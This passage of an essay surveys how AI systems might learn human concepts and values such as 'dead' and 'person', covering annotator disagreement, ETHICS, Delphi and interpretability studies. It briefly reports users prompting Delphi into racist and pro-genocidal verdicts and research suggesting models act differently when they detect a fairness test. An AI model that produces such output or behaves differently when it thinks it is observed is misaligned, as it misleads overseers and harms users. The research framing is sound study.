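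Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he expects more overlap than this. He would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons much like ours, because electrons are part of the world that both humans and AIs have to predict. He expects less overlap for concepts that depend on what a mind can do, and the least for those that depend on the mind itself. His example was "easy to understand", which people tend to treat as a property of a textbook. It also depends on the reader's brain, and an AI that never experiences effort might have no equivalent. He thinks human values are full of such concepts.

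"Dead" seems to depend partly on facts about the patient and partly on the observer's mind. Blood flow in the patient's brain is independent of the observer, but whether losing consciousness matters more than losing a heartbeat may well depend on what the observer cares about. "Person" in the moral sense depends even more on the observer's mind if, as many people think, we recognise persons partly by imagining what it is like to be them.

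Another commenter answered that an AI could learn such concepts by studying people. It has to predict people, whose behaviour depends on their values, so an accurate model of them would include those values. A doctor can learn what a patient finds painful without feeling it herself. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could never represent a human boundary. The AI could represent a Catholic bishop's boundary and a transplant surgeon's equally well, but this would not give it a reason to prefer either.

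Evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar concepts would only weakly support Wentworth's view, because developers train most of them on much the same human writing and photographs. *Natural abstractions*, part of Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

### How values can shape a category without making it arbitrary

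The writer Zack M. Davis argues in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) that people are not free to put a boundary wherever they like, even if values determine it. He thinks the purpose of a category is to help people predict things, and that some categories do this better than others.

Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 8 at random and you have to guess it. With no information, your best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. If you learn whether the number is odd or even, the error falls only to 5. If you learn whether it is in the lower or upper half, the error falls to 1.25. Both answers eliminate four of the eight numbers, but the second is much more useful because the four that remain are close together.

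On this view, values enter when people choose which differences to care about. Cyanide and hemlock have little in common for a chemist who has never heard of human beings, but they belong together for anyone who cares about human health. Once people have decided what they want to predict, the facts determine which categories work best. Davis's account can be applied to death with a made-up example. Score each patient 1 or 0 for the capacity for consciousness (c), unaided breathing (b) and heartbeat (h). A healthy person scores 1 on all three and a corpse scores 0. The distance between two patients x and y is

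d(x, y) = w_c(x_c − y_c)² + w_b(x_b − y_b)² + w_h(x_h − y_h)²

where each weight w measures how much someone cares about that feature. Now group every patient with the healthy person or the corpse, whichever is closer.

| Weights for consciousness, breathing and heartbeat | Vegetative patient (0, 1, 1) | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | alive (distance 1 from healthy, 2 from corpse) | dead (2 from healthy, 1 from corpse) |
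| 3, 1, 1 | dead (3 from healthy, 2 from corpse) | dead (4 from healthy, 1 from corpse) |
| 1, 1, 3 | alive (1 from healthy, 4 from corpse) | alive (2 from healthy, 3 from corpse) |

The answers in the rows match those of US law, the higher-brain view and the older heart-and-lung rule. The people in the example are all careful and honest, and they agree about the patients' condition. They differ only in the weights they use.

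Davis objects to moving a category's boundary in order to gain from the consequences of the label. He imagines an engineer who programs a factory's sorting machine and also owns a share in the factory's supplier. The factory pays more for one kind of object, so the engineer widens that category slightly. The machine then sorts less accurately and he makes more money, which Davis regards as a form of deception. His objection would also apply to doctors who widened the definition of "dead" only to obtain more organs, while families still understood the word in its old sense. It doesn't apply to someone who sincerely thinks that consciousness is what matters about being alive. It is unclear whether it applies to the Harvard committee, which gave the need for organs as a reason for its definition but did so openly.

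### Contested concepts and open texture

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that for some concepts, disagreement is part of normal use. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He called them essentially contested because people dispute their proper use endlessly and with good reasons on each side. As Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, summarises the idea, such a concept combines description with appraisal in a way that no amount of evidence can resolve. (His own subject is the disputed term "artificial general intelligence".)

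Gallie set several conditions, and "person" meets them better than "dead" does.

| Gallie's condition | "Dead" | "Person" in the moral sense |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | no | partly: it gives high standing, but most traditions don't require anyone to earn it |
| The thing valued has several parts, which people rank differently | people do rank heartbeat, breathing and consciousness differently | yes: reason, feeling, relationships, being human |
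| New circumstances can change its use | yes | yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | mostly specialists and some families | yes |
| All sides look back to a shared model | they agree about corpses, but nobody tries to live up to one | they agree about ordinary adults |
| Competition between the sides improves the concept | doubtful | plausible, given the campaigns against slavery |

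Some African philosophers' accounts of personhood come closer to meeting Gallie's first condition. Ifeanyi Menkiti, for example, argued in 1984 that people become persons by degrees as they take on a role in their community. But even for "person", Gallie's account predicts only that the dispute will continue. It can't show that there is no right answer, since people can also disagree endlessly about a question that is just very hard.

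The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was interested in disputes that do end, and applied Waismann's idea of open texture to law. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought that whoever made the rule had not considered this, and so had not decided whether children's pleasure should give way to quiet in the park. A judge has to make that choice, and in doing so she also settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

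Hart's account fits the legal history of death well. Before ventilators, lawmakers had never needed to choose between heartbeat and brain function. Legislators then chose, and most cases became routine again until surgeons began to restart circulation in donors. Hart's account also fits the Alabama embryo case, although the court presented its answer as following from existing law.

Open texture explains much less about abortion. People have known about pregnancy and abortion for thousands of years, so the dispute over the fetus didn't arise from a case no one foresaw. Gallie's account is more useful there. The distinction matters to developers because a ruling can supply the missing label for a frozen embryo under one statute, but a ruling on whether a fetus is a person in the moral sense would itself be disputed.

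### The possibility that one side is wrong

According to realists, people who disagree about a boundary may be using the same concept, and some of them may be mistaken. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended this view for words such as "gold". The ancient Greeks could not have distinguished gold from every similar metal. Putnam held that a Greek who called one of those metals gold was wrong, even if every other Greek would have agreed, because their word referred to whatever had the same underlying nature as their samples. Chemists later discovered that nature.

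A realist can treat "dead" in the same way. People learned the word from corpses, and biologists can investigate what happened to those bodies. Bernat and Shewmon argue as though the realist is right, since each believes the other is wrong about whether a brain-dead patient's body is still a living organism. But corpses have no heartbeat, have no brain function and no longer work as organisms, and the corpses alone don't show which of these is the underlying nature of death.

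There is a powerful argument for realism about "person". If usage fixed the boundary, a society that agreed that slaves were not persons would have been right by its own standards, and the first people to object would have been misusing the word. Most of us think the objectors were right. Non-realists can reply that we are judging the society by our own values, or that slaveholders applied their own principles inconsistently. Those replies are reasonable, but the realist's explanation is simpler.

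It is harder to say what would make a moral boundary correct. Some realists have tried to extend Putnam's account to moral words. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected by imagining a planet whose people use "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but apply it to different things. If the word worked like "gold", we would conclude that they meant something else by it. But most people feel that the planet's inhabitants disagree with us about what is good. This intuition supports the realist's claim that both sides share a concept, but it undermines the idea that samples determine what the concept refers to.

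Realism makes learning from labels look promising only if people are usually right. Suppose 101 annotators judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being correct. The majority will then be correct about 98% of the time, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding annotators makes an error more likely. Developers have no answer key for a disputed moral boundary, so they can't check which situation they are in. For example, a model trained on majority opinion in a slaveholding society would have learned the majority's mistake about slavery.

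### Whether concepts have to come before values

Rane and colleagues argue that developers should make sure AI systems share our concepts before trying to give them our values. An adult and a young child may both want to share juice equally, but the child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. They have the same value but will disagree about what is fair, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. The researchers give the more serious example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk, so a stronger commitment to protecting pedestrians would not have helped.

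The researchers also warn that using a word correctly is weak evidence of sharing the concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits would not tell the linguist which. People usually work out what others mean because they have similar bodies and experiences and can correct misunderstandings as they talk. Even that is often not enough for complex concepts such as love and democracy. The researchers therefore recommend that AI systems keep refining their concepts through interaction with people, as well as learning from fixed data.

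Their order makes sense for the factual part of "dead". A hospital system should learn that a vegetative patient usually breathes unaided and that a ventilated patient's warm skin doesn't show that her brain is working. But if Yudkowsky is right, a system can't learn exactly where death begins before it learns how much to care about death, because where people draw the line already reflects what they care about. An adult and a child who disagree about the juice can settle the dispute by pouring it back into identical glasses, but two people who disagree about whether an embryo is a person may have no comparable test.

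### Does past usage settle new cases?

Hart thought that past usage does not settle every case. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, replied that when no rule clearly covers a case, judges must still follow the principles that best explain and justify earlier decisions, and that these nearly always favour one answer. If Dworkin is right, a model could in principle work out the answer to a new case from the old ones, provided it learned the reasons for the earlier verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves.

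The history of brain death gives Dworkin limited support. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers knew the old cases thoroughly and still drew different principles from them. Embryo models may lead to the same kind of disagreement. In such cases an AI system may be able to predict what people will eventually decide, perhaps from their politics or religion. The forecast would be useful, but it would not show that their earlier judgments required that decision.

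### Can a model learn the values behind a boundary?

Yudkowsky has said he never doubted that a superintelligent machine could model people accurately. He doubts whether developers can make it act on the right part of that model. He and Wentworth both accept that a machine could learn a great deal about human values, but they disagree about how easily developers could find that knowledge inside the machine and use it.

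A rule that fits the labels on familiar cases can still misclassify a new one. In the made-up example, equal weights matched US law on both patients. But a patient might be awake while machines do the work of her heart and lungs, so that she scores 1 for consciousness and 0 for breathing and heartbeat. With equal weights, she is at distance 2 from the healthy person and 1 from the corpse, so the rule classes her as dead. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weights that make the vegetative patient alive make this patient dead. Most people seem to think that either consciousness or unaided breathing is enough for life, and a rule of this form can't express that with any set of weights.

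A better model could learn an "either-or" rule, and one trained on people's written reasons probably would. The problem is harder when people have no settled values about a case. The builder in Yudkowsky's story had never thought about molecular paperclips and would have agonised before deciding. If his decision would have depended on his mood or on who argued with him first, he had no existing answer for the machine to learn.

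### Is a change of boundary a discovery or a decision?

The acceptance of brain death involved both a discovery, like the one that led biologists to stop classing whales as fish, and a decision, like the British Parliament's adoption of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Doctors discovered that some patients' brains had irreversibly stopped working while their hearts still beat. The President's Commission then decided to use the words "is dead" in its statute, as if it were reporting another discovery.

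Later events make the boundary look more like a decision than a discovery. When Shewmon's cases cast doubt on the Commission's main reason for the boundary, most members of the President's Council kept the boundary and changed the reason. A realist can answer that scientists also sometimes reach a true conclusion before they can fully explain it. But scientists can usually describe a result that would make them give up the conclusion, and it is hard to think of a result that would make all defenders of brain death give up theirs.

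Yudkowsky's own view has elements of both positions. He wrote that moral arguments draw and redraw boundaries, and that when the boundary concerns something people value for its own sake, the argument clarifies their values and thereby changes them. This suggests discovery, because the argument clarifies values people already have, but also decision, because it changes those values.

Developers can't avoid the question of whether a new moral boundary is discovered or decided, because the answer affects who may update a model. If it is discovered, a system that reasons well might find it before the public does, as some people recognized that slavery was wrong before most others did. But if people decide where the boundary goes, a system that moved it by itself would be making a choice that belongs to those who have to live with it, however good its reasoning was.

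## Training models on moral judgments that conflict

When annotators disagree about a case, developers can train the model on only the majority's answer or on every answer. A model trained only on majority answers gets little information about which cases divide people.

### One label or all of them

Imagine that 100 annotators read about a patient in a coma. Fifty-seven answer "dead" and 43 answer "not dead", about the same split as in the Ohio survey. Majority voting turns this into the single label "dead".

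Developers who keep all 100 answers usually train the model by minimising its cross-entropy loss. If a share q of the annotators answered "dead" and the model gives "dead" a probability of p, the average loss on this patient is

L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

The slope of this curve is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.68, when the model predicts 0.57, the share of annotators who answered "dead". Predicting 0.99 would almost triple the loss to 1.99, because 43 of the answers contradict that nearly certain prediction. Under majority voting q becomes 1, so the loss keeps falling as p rises, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

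Few datasets have 100 answers per case. Suppose developers ask only three annotators, chosen at random from a population in which 57% would call a patient dead and 43% would not. The majority of the three will answer "dead" only about 60% of the time, so the label depends largely on who was asked. Three answers can't reliably show how people would split over one patient, but a model trained on every answer can combine the answers about many similar patients, and its prediction should approach 57%.

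### Two camps or general doubt

A split of 57 to 43 can have different causes. In one version of the example, all 100 annotators are certain of their answers. Fifty-seven think that permanent loss of consciousness is death and take this coma to be permanent, while 43 think that anyone who still breathes unaided is alive. In another version, all 100 think that permanent loss of consciousness is death, but the description doesn't show whether the coma is permanent, so each annotator is unsure and has a 57% chance of answering "dead".

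| | Two certain camps | Everyone unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Call this patient dead | 57% | 57% |
| Give the same answer if asked again | 100% | 51% |
| Call both this patient and a second one like her dead | 57% | 32% |
| Call her dead after a scan proves she will never wake | 57% | 100% |

The 51% is 0.57² + 0.43², the chance that two independent answers match, and the 32% is 0.57². A model trained on the answers about the original patient would predict 0.57 in both versions. To predict the answers about the patient with the scan, it would need information about which version was true. Developers can find out by recording who gave each answer and by asking some annotators the same question twice. They can't tell from a dataset that lists only the share of "dead" answers for each case.

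### Many rules that fit the same answers

Training on every answer does not help if the training cases leave out some kinds of patient. Imagine a hospital where every patient who has permanently lost consciousness (c = 1) also needs a ventilator to breathe (v = 1), and no other patient has either problem. Annotators call the unconscious patients dead 86% of the time and never call the others dead. Every rule of the form

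p = a·c + (0.86 − a)·v

predicts these shares perfectly, whatever value a takes between 0 and 0.86. The rules disagree as soon as one problem occurs without the other.

| Patient | a = 0.86 | a = 0.34 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently unconscious, on a ventilator | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | 86% | 34% | 0% |
| Awake, on a ventilator | 0% | 52% | 86% |

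Setting a to 0.34 matches what people in Ohio said about a vegetative patient, but then the rule predicts that half of all annotators would call an awake patient dead, when almost nobody would. The rule p = 0.34c + 0.52cv gives sensible answers in all three rows, because the ventilator counts only if the patient is also unconscious. Developers could not discover that this rule is better from the hospital's own patients, because all four rules have the same loss on them.

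### ETHICS, a dataset without hard cases

The best-known early dataset of moral judgments left out cases that people disagreed about. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced this dataset, ETHICS, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, keeping only stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

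RoBERTa-large, one of the language models the researchers trained, judged 90.4% of the everyday scenarios correctly, but only 63.4% of a harder set filtered to remove examples with superficial clues. Its ratings of well-being were also erratic, placing winning $100,000 above winning $101,000 and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues then collected about 1,000 stories that had split the Reddit voters and tested whether three models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. Given one divisive story and one clear story, the models were less certain about the divisive one 56%, 58% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These weak results are not surprising, because the models had trained only on cases that people agreed about.

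Indian annotators gave the expected answer to 93.9% of the filtered everyday scenarios, and some of the remaining 6.1% probably reflects cultural differences rather than mistakes. *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, also excludes examples on which evaluators were split.

### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and receive a moral verdict from a system called Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They had trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments drawn from earlier datasets, including ETHICS. Delphi could respond sensibly to small changes in a situation. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new examples from the same collection, it gave the expected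 judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model.

The public submitted more than four million queries and quickly found worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon after it made visitors accept terms and conditions before asking questions. These failures are compatible with Delphi's high test accuracy because the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, while visitors could type anything.

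The most detailed criticism came from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They made several separate objections:

- Some of the labels were not moral judgments. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.
- The annotators were less diverse than Delphi's developers suggested. In the source datasets that reported who the annotators were, most were white and lived in the United States.
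- The researchers used a majority vote of three crowdworkers as the correct answer.
- A system that announces "it's wrong" tells people what to do, even if its developers meant only to describe opinion.
- An average of people's judgments can't replace ethics, because societies work out their norms through debate and dissent.
- Nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdicts.

Better data could answer the complaints about labels and annotators, and different wording would partly answer the complaint that Delphi tells people what to do. If Delphi's answer had been worded as "most American crowdworkers would disapprove", a visitor could have accepted it and still disagreed with the crowdworkers. The objection to averaging is more fundamental, because moral arguments that are later accepted, such as the case against slavery, often start with a minority.

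The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white, and reports pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. It also reports that Delphi beat GPT-4, which scored 79.5%. That comparison favours Delphi, since GPT-4 had not been trained on this collection or seen examples of how its answers were worded. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so much of its original deficit may have come from unfamiliarity with the task rather than poor moral judgment.

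To deal with the biases, Jiang and colleagues turn to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding moral principles by looking for patterns in many people's judgments. He later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgments. The researchers similarly want to combine learning from examples with rules imposed from above. Rules could fix some clear mistakes. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because of being in a hurry. But opposing sides would want different rules on the status of an embryo.

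Developers now train general-purpose language models instead of relying on separate models like Delphi for moral verdicts. These models learn from vast amounts of text, and developers then adjust their behaviour using people's preferences between answers, written principles and feedback from other models. ETHICS is still useful as a test. Conflicting labels remain a problem in the newer approach because annotators also disagree about which answer they prefer.

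### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually report how far annotators agree after allowing for chance. For two annotators, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two annotators who each call 57% of patients dead would agree 51% of the time by chance, so if they agree on 80% of patients, kappa is 0.59. If both call only 5% of patients dead, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so agreeing on 91% gives a kappa of just 0.05. Raw agreement can therefore look impressive when nearly every case is easy.

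Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators labeled 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed more on which option was better for a particular person in the story (kappa of 0.92) than on whether that person was playing a good, bad or neutral role (0.71).

These statistics cannot distinguish annotators who are split into two confident groups from annotators who are all unsure. For the comatose patient, two randomly chosen annotators would agree about 51% of the time in either case. High agreement also does not show that the labels are right, because annotators can agree because they learned the same definition.

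*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much annotators' training matters. It contains short German passages labelled by whether they moralise, meaning that they use a moral value to support a demand. Five people later labelled the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. The two student assistants, with a few months' experience, labelled 23–24% of the passages as moralising. The three experts, with more than a year on the project, labelled 38% on average and agreed with one another more than the students did. Language models labelled 59% as moralising.

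With only five people, the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense. The project's definition was broader than the everyday idea of moralising, and the experts knew that definition better. Their agreement is therefore evidence that people can learn a shared boundary, but not that they had one before they joined the project. Doctors' agreement about brain death may likewise come largely from their training.

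The same project also shows that annotators can agree well and still miss cases. Two annotators with a background in linguistics sorted each passage in the full corpus, with a kappa of 0.71. Three experts then checked the test set passages labelled neutral and reclassified 278 of them as moralising. Moralising passages make up 45% of the test set but only 18% of the training set, mainly because the experts had no time to check the training set. A model that learned the training labels perfectly would probably appear to label too few test passages as moralising.

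### Models that keep the disagreement

If developers know who gave each label, they can train a model to predict each annotator's answers. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this with 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, the annotators recorded whether the tweet expressed the virtue, the matching vice or neither.

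Most tweets had only three or four labels, and some annotators never saw the same tweets as others. The researchers therefore measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing answers:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement was low to moderate throughout, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

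Ren and colleagues compared three models built on BERT, an older language model. One ignored who the annotator was. Another adjusted its predictions using three numbers per annotator, representing how readily that person used each label. The most flexible model gave each annotator a separate set of weights, so it could learn that two people read the same tweet differently. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

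| Moral concern | Ignores the annotator | Adjusts for labelling habits | Separate weights for each annotator | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Some of the disagreement was therefore predictable rather than random. About 4 of the 10 points gained came from knowing how freely each annotator used each label. Simple counts of each person's labels worked roughly as well as the learned numbers. The other 6 came from letting the effect of the annotator depend on the tweet. One would expect this kind of difference if people used different criteria, as the two camps do in the coma example.

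The flexible model did worse, however, when the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the combined labels. They blame gaps in the data, which forced the model to guess how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen. The model also can't predict a new person's answers without some of that person's labels. The annotators were identifying values in other people's tweets, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people judge right and wrong.

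A system may only need to predict whether people will disagree, not who will. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict this for arguments on controversial subjects such as politics and religion. Four annotators had recorded which values each argument appealed to, such as achievement or personal security. The researchers counted an argument as subjective for a value if the annotators did not all agree on whether it appealed to that value.

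Researchers tried two ways of predicting where four annotators would disagree. The first was to train a separate model to predict each annotator's answers, then check whether the predictions differed. This gave average F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing, and found at most 40% of the disagreements. The models may have favoured answers common to all four annotators, which would hide the places where one of them differed. The second was to train a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed, which gave scores of 0.65 to 0.80.

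This result is encouraging for a hospital system that should refer divisive cases to a person. The ETHICS models could hardly recognise such cases from their own uncertainty, but these models learned to do so from examples of disagreement. The tasks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable. The labels also mix careless mistakes with real disagreement. There were only four annotators, all from Western backgrounds, and they may have agreed on many arguments that would divide a wider public.

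*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets developers choose whose answers count when annotators disagree. A model learns to predict each annotator's answers. The developer then decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills the seats at random, predicts each juror's answer, averages the answers within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

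In the case of the comatose patient, a 12-person jury with seven members from the consciousness camp and five from the breathing camp would lean towards "dead", and a jury with the numbers reversed would lean towards "not dead". Majority voting involves the same kind of choice, because the result depends on who signed up to label, but nobody notices it. Jury learning makes the choice visible, but the developer still has to justify it. The method also works best if people with the same recorded characteristics judge alike. Ren and colleagues cite research showing that models often gain more from learning individuals' habits than from learning patterns shared by a demographic group.

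### Looking for moral concepts inside models

A model could predict moral labels well by learning which words tend to appear with them. To find out whether it has learned anything more, researchers examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the same five moral concerns as in the tweets, except that they called purity "sanctity". For care, for instance, they took the average hidden state for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for scenarios about other concerns or ordinary social norms:

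v = mean(h for care) − mean(h for the comparison scenarios)

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled, and the directions separated the posts in ways that matched the labels. Adding a multiple of a direction to a model's hidden state shifted its answers predictably, which shows that the directions affect what models do. The structure existed before developers trained the models to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral concepts can emerge from language alone.

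Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, reported a stricter test of what such components respond to. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgment and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of the three. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words, one better than the other. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of reasoning, or only in how good a thing or situation was. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers tested 14 models on those pairs, with and without the word "morally".

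They first identified ten attention heads in each model that affected its moral answers. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones.) On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads erased 37–39% of the difference between how the models judged acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, while removing ten random heads erased 1–3%. But the heads were about as important for the other judgments about conduct. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt included "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. The models therefore seemed to use the same heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

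Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a second network picks out of the hidden states. The features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. When asked which standard a pair involved, the models ranked the annotators' answer first 81–92% of the time. But information about the standard had little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the direction that carried this information weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2–11%.

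These findings do not refute Yu and colleagues, who compared moral scenarios with one another and with social norms, which are a better control than neutral text. A model can represent which moral concern a scenario raises and still use a general mechanism to reach its verdict. But the stricter test undermines the inference that a component is specifically moral because it responds more to moral prompts than to neutral ones.

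Neither study looked for the concepts "dead" or "person". Wentworth hoped that training would make a system use the human concepts it had already learned. To check this, developers would need similar controls. They could describe the same brain-dead patient with and without the word "dead", and also use the word in phrases such as "dead battery". A feature that responded as strongly to the battery as to the patient would be tracking the word.

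The way a model learns a person's race and gender can also affect its decisions. Shafiei and colleagues gave 14 models moral dilemmas that either stated these traits or made the model infer them from a logic puzzle. Learning the traits turned the model's decision against that person more often when it had to infer them than when they were stated, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The difference remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles, so failure to identify the person doesn't explain it. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat explicit labels as a sign that someone is testing their fairness.

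### Inferring concepts and values together

Models can also learn from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers what she wants, which researchers represent as a reward function R. If ζ is the observed sequence of actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

The standard method assumes that the person understands her situation correctly. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this can go wrong. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that it is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant. The researchers' solution is to infer her reward function and her simplified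 picture of the world, T̃, at the same time:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They tested this on small grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had notches that a traveller could walk through, but some simulated travellers treated the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, a traveller preferred the pink goal but could reach it without using a notch in only one of three mazes, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink and didn't understand the notches.

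One hundred people then watched the same paths. In the hardest case, 70% correctly identified the traveller's preference, compared with 98–99% in the three easier cases. People's inferences had a correlation of 0.970 with those of the joint method and 0.757 with those of the standard one. Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the standard method's failure in the hardest case is more informative than the difference between the correlations.

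A made-up hospital example shows how the joint method might apply to death. A doctor switches off a brain-dead patient's ventilator and later works all night to save a conscious patient. An observer considers four explanations and at first thinks they are equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance she switches off the ventilator | Chance she works all night | Probability after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
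| Values life, judges death by the brain | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Values life, judges death by heartbeat | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Indifferent to life, judges death by the brain | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Indifferent to life, judges death by heartbeat | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The observer puts the chance that she values life at about 83%. An observer who assumed that she judged death by heartbeat would consider only the second and fourth explanations and put that chance at 33%. A system that watched doctors without considering their concept of death could therefore learn that they care little about killing.

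The method needs a list of possible concepts to choose from. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that travellers might overlook the notches, and they accept that real situations have far too many features for a simple list. Their mazes also have a correct map, so a traveller who treats a notch as a wall is mistaken, whereas doctors who disagree about brain death have no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

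## Tests of working language models on moral borderline cases

People increasingly ask general-purpose language models for moral advice. Researchers can test these models much as psychologists test people, by changing a case slightly and asking again.

### The same story told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. A fifth model then rewrote each story in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the central conflict. On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the stories unchanged and changed the instructions.

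| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small details | a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Narration | third person, or first person without the forum's slang | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions | in the developer's standing instructions, not the user's message | 22.5% |
| Order of the answer | explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
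| Type of request | the story alone, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

When the researchers ran the original prompt three times, the models' verdicts varied between runs on 8.3% of the stories, so the effect of small details is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. GPT-4.1 may be an exception, since small details changed 7.3% of its verdicts, while its three runs differed on only 3.9% of stories.

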